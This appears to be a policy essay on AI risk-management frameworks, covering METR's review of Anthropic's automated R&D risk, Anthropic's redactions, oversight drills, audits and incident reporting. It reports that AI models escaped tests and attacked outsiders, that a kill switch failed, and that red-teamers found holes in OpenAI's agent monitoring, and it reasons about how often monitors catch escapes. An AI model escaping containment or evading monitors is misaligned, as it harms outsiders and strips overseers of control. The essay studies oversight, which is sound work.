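According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but it was plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR therefore agreed with Anthropic that the immediate danger was low but disputed how it had handled the early warning. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to consider these two questions separately.

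On the same day in November, METR published a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models' test scores, as well as forecasts for a future model, but did not try the unreleased models.

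Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the same data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgement very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

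Anthropic staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

If computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms may have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, as in Anthropic's example. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much labour. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at roughly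 tenfold.

Cotra's figure agrees with the staff's estimate, but this is weak evidence because her figure depends on a very simple model and the staff voted with emoji. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

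That concern is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder overseeing its policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic decided what to remove and also had a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, so readers can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company.

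METR had some safeguards. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It kept control of its conclusions and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

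Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The check would have helped show whether the company was giving safety the resources it had promised in Seoul.

An outside review with less access can be easier to publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they could check Anthropic's argument much more easily than the facts behind it.

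A government could reduce this trade-off between access and openness by having its own cleared experts inspect the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recommends that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on a single reviewer whose access depends on the company.

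### Whether good frameworks reduce harm

Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of AI risk management uncertain because real-world evidence is lacking. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's risk-management frameworks as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between typical and leading frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but only on the assumption that better frameworks reduce risk.

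Researchers would struggle to test that assumption now because catastrophes are rare, the frameworks are only a few years old, and companies keep changing both their frameworks and models. Other fields have been planning for disasters for longer, with mixed results.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people that a danger is manageable but that nobody could carry out. Clarke's examples include plans for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station, surviving a nuclear war and cleaning up a huge oil spill. The organisations that wrote these plans had little or no experience of such events.

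Before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the companies that ran the oil terminal had a plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. The equipment took more than twice as long to arrive, partly because it was not on the barge that was supposed to carry it. Better preparation would have prevented that delay, but not solved the deeper problem that nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a large spill at sea.

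AI companies can make both kinds of mistake. OpenAI's kill switch, which failed in September 2026, resembles the barge, because the company knew how to build a working switch and later did. A promise to control a system far more capable than its developers would be more like the promise to clean up the sea. A company would be writing a fantasy if it presented its research on that problem as a safeguard it could rely on, but not if it described the research as unsolved.

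Scores for framework documents don't reliably show whether a plan would work. In a detailed but unrealistic plan, a company could name responsible managers, set thresholds, list safeguards and promise regular reviews. The plan would score high on many of the 65 criteria, because they mainly reward describing a process, whether or not it would work.

### Health security scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second. Both then had higher death rates from COVID-19 than many countries with lower scores.

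*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey and colleagues, 2020) found that the index's scores were a poor guide to how well wealthy countries handled the early pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a much larger study of 177 countries, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates. It also found that countries where people trusted their government and each other tended to have fewer infections.

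Later work was more favorable to the index. Countries with high scores tend to count deaths more completely and to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for age and unreported deaths, and found that better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality. The result depended on the choice of excess-death estimates, so the question is still open.

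A simple comparison of AI companies would be misleading for similar reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best-graded frameworks, and they are also the companies that disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. But both companies build unusually capable models, and a company with weaker monitoring might have had an escape without noticing it, so the comparison doesn't show that good frameworks cause escapes.

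One component of OpenAI's grade does look like an early warning. The company had scored only 10%, the lowest of the twelve, for stating how well it needed to contain models at each level of ability, a weakness that its overall score of 33% didn't reveal. A single case can't establish that component scores predict accidents, but it is another reason to check them as well as the average.

### Drills, audits and incident data

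A drill can show whether a company can carry out its plan. Staff could stage a model's escape without warning the people on duty, then record how long those people take to notice, decide what to do and stop the model. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills in its framework. Outsiders can run similar exercises. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, though METR had not verified this.

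A few successful drills don't prove much, because a stopping mechanism that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row.

Audits are better suited to promises that a company has to keep every day. An auditor could choose 30 past releases and training runs at random, then check whether the required tests were done beforehand and the right person gave approval. Among the companies in the study of twelve frameworks, G42 promised annual outside audits. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviews can't establish whether its procedures made anyone safer.

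To learn about harm, researchers need records of incidents and near misses from many companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US government's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, assigned a member in October to set up ways of reporting incidents.

Raw counts won't be enough, as the COVID-19 studies found. Suppose two companies each carry out 2,000 training runs, and the first reports nine escapes while the second reports three. In drills, the first company's monitors catch 18 of 20 staged escapes, and the second company's catch four. If the monitors detect real escapes at the same rates, the first company had about ten and the second, despite reporting fewer, had about 15.

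Reports therefore need to include how many runs took place, how capable the models were and how often the monitors catch a staged incident. With several years of such records, researchers could test whether companies with better frameworks have fewer serious incidents.
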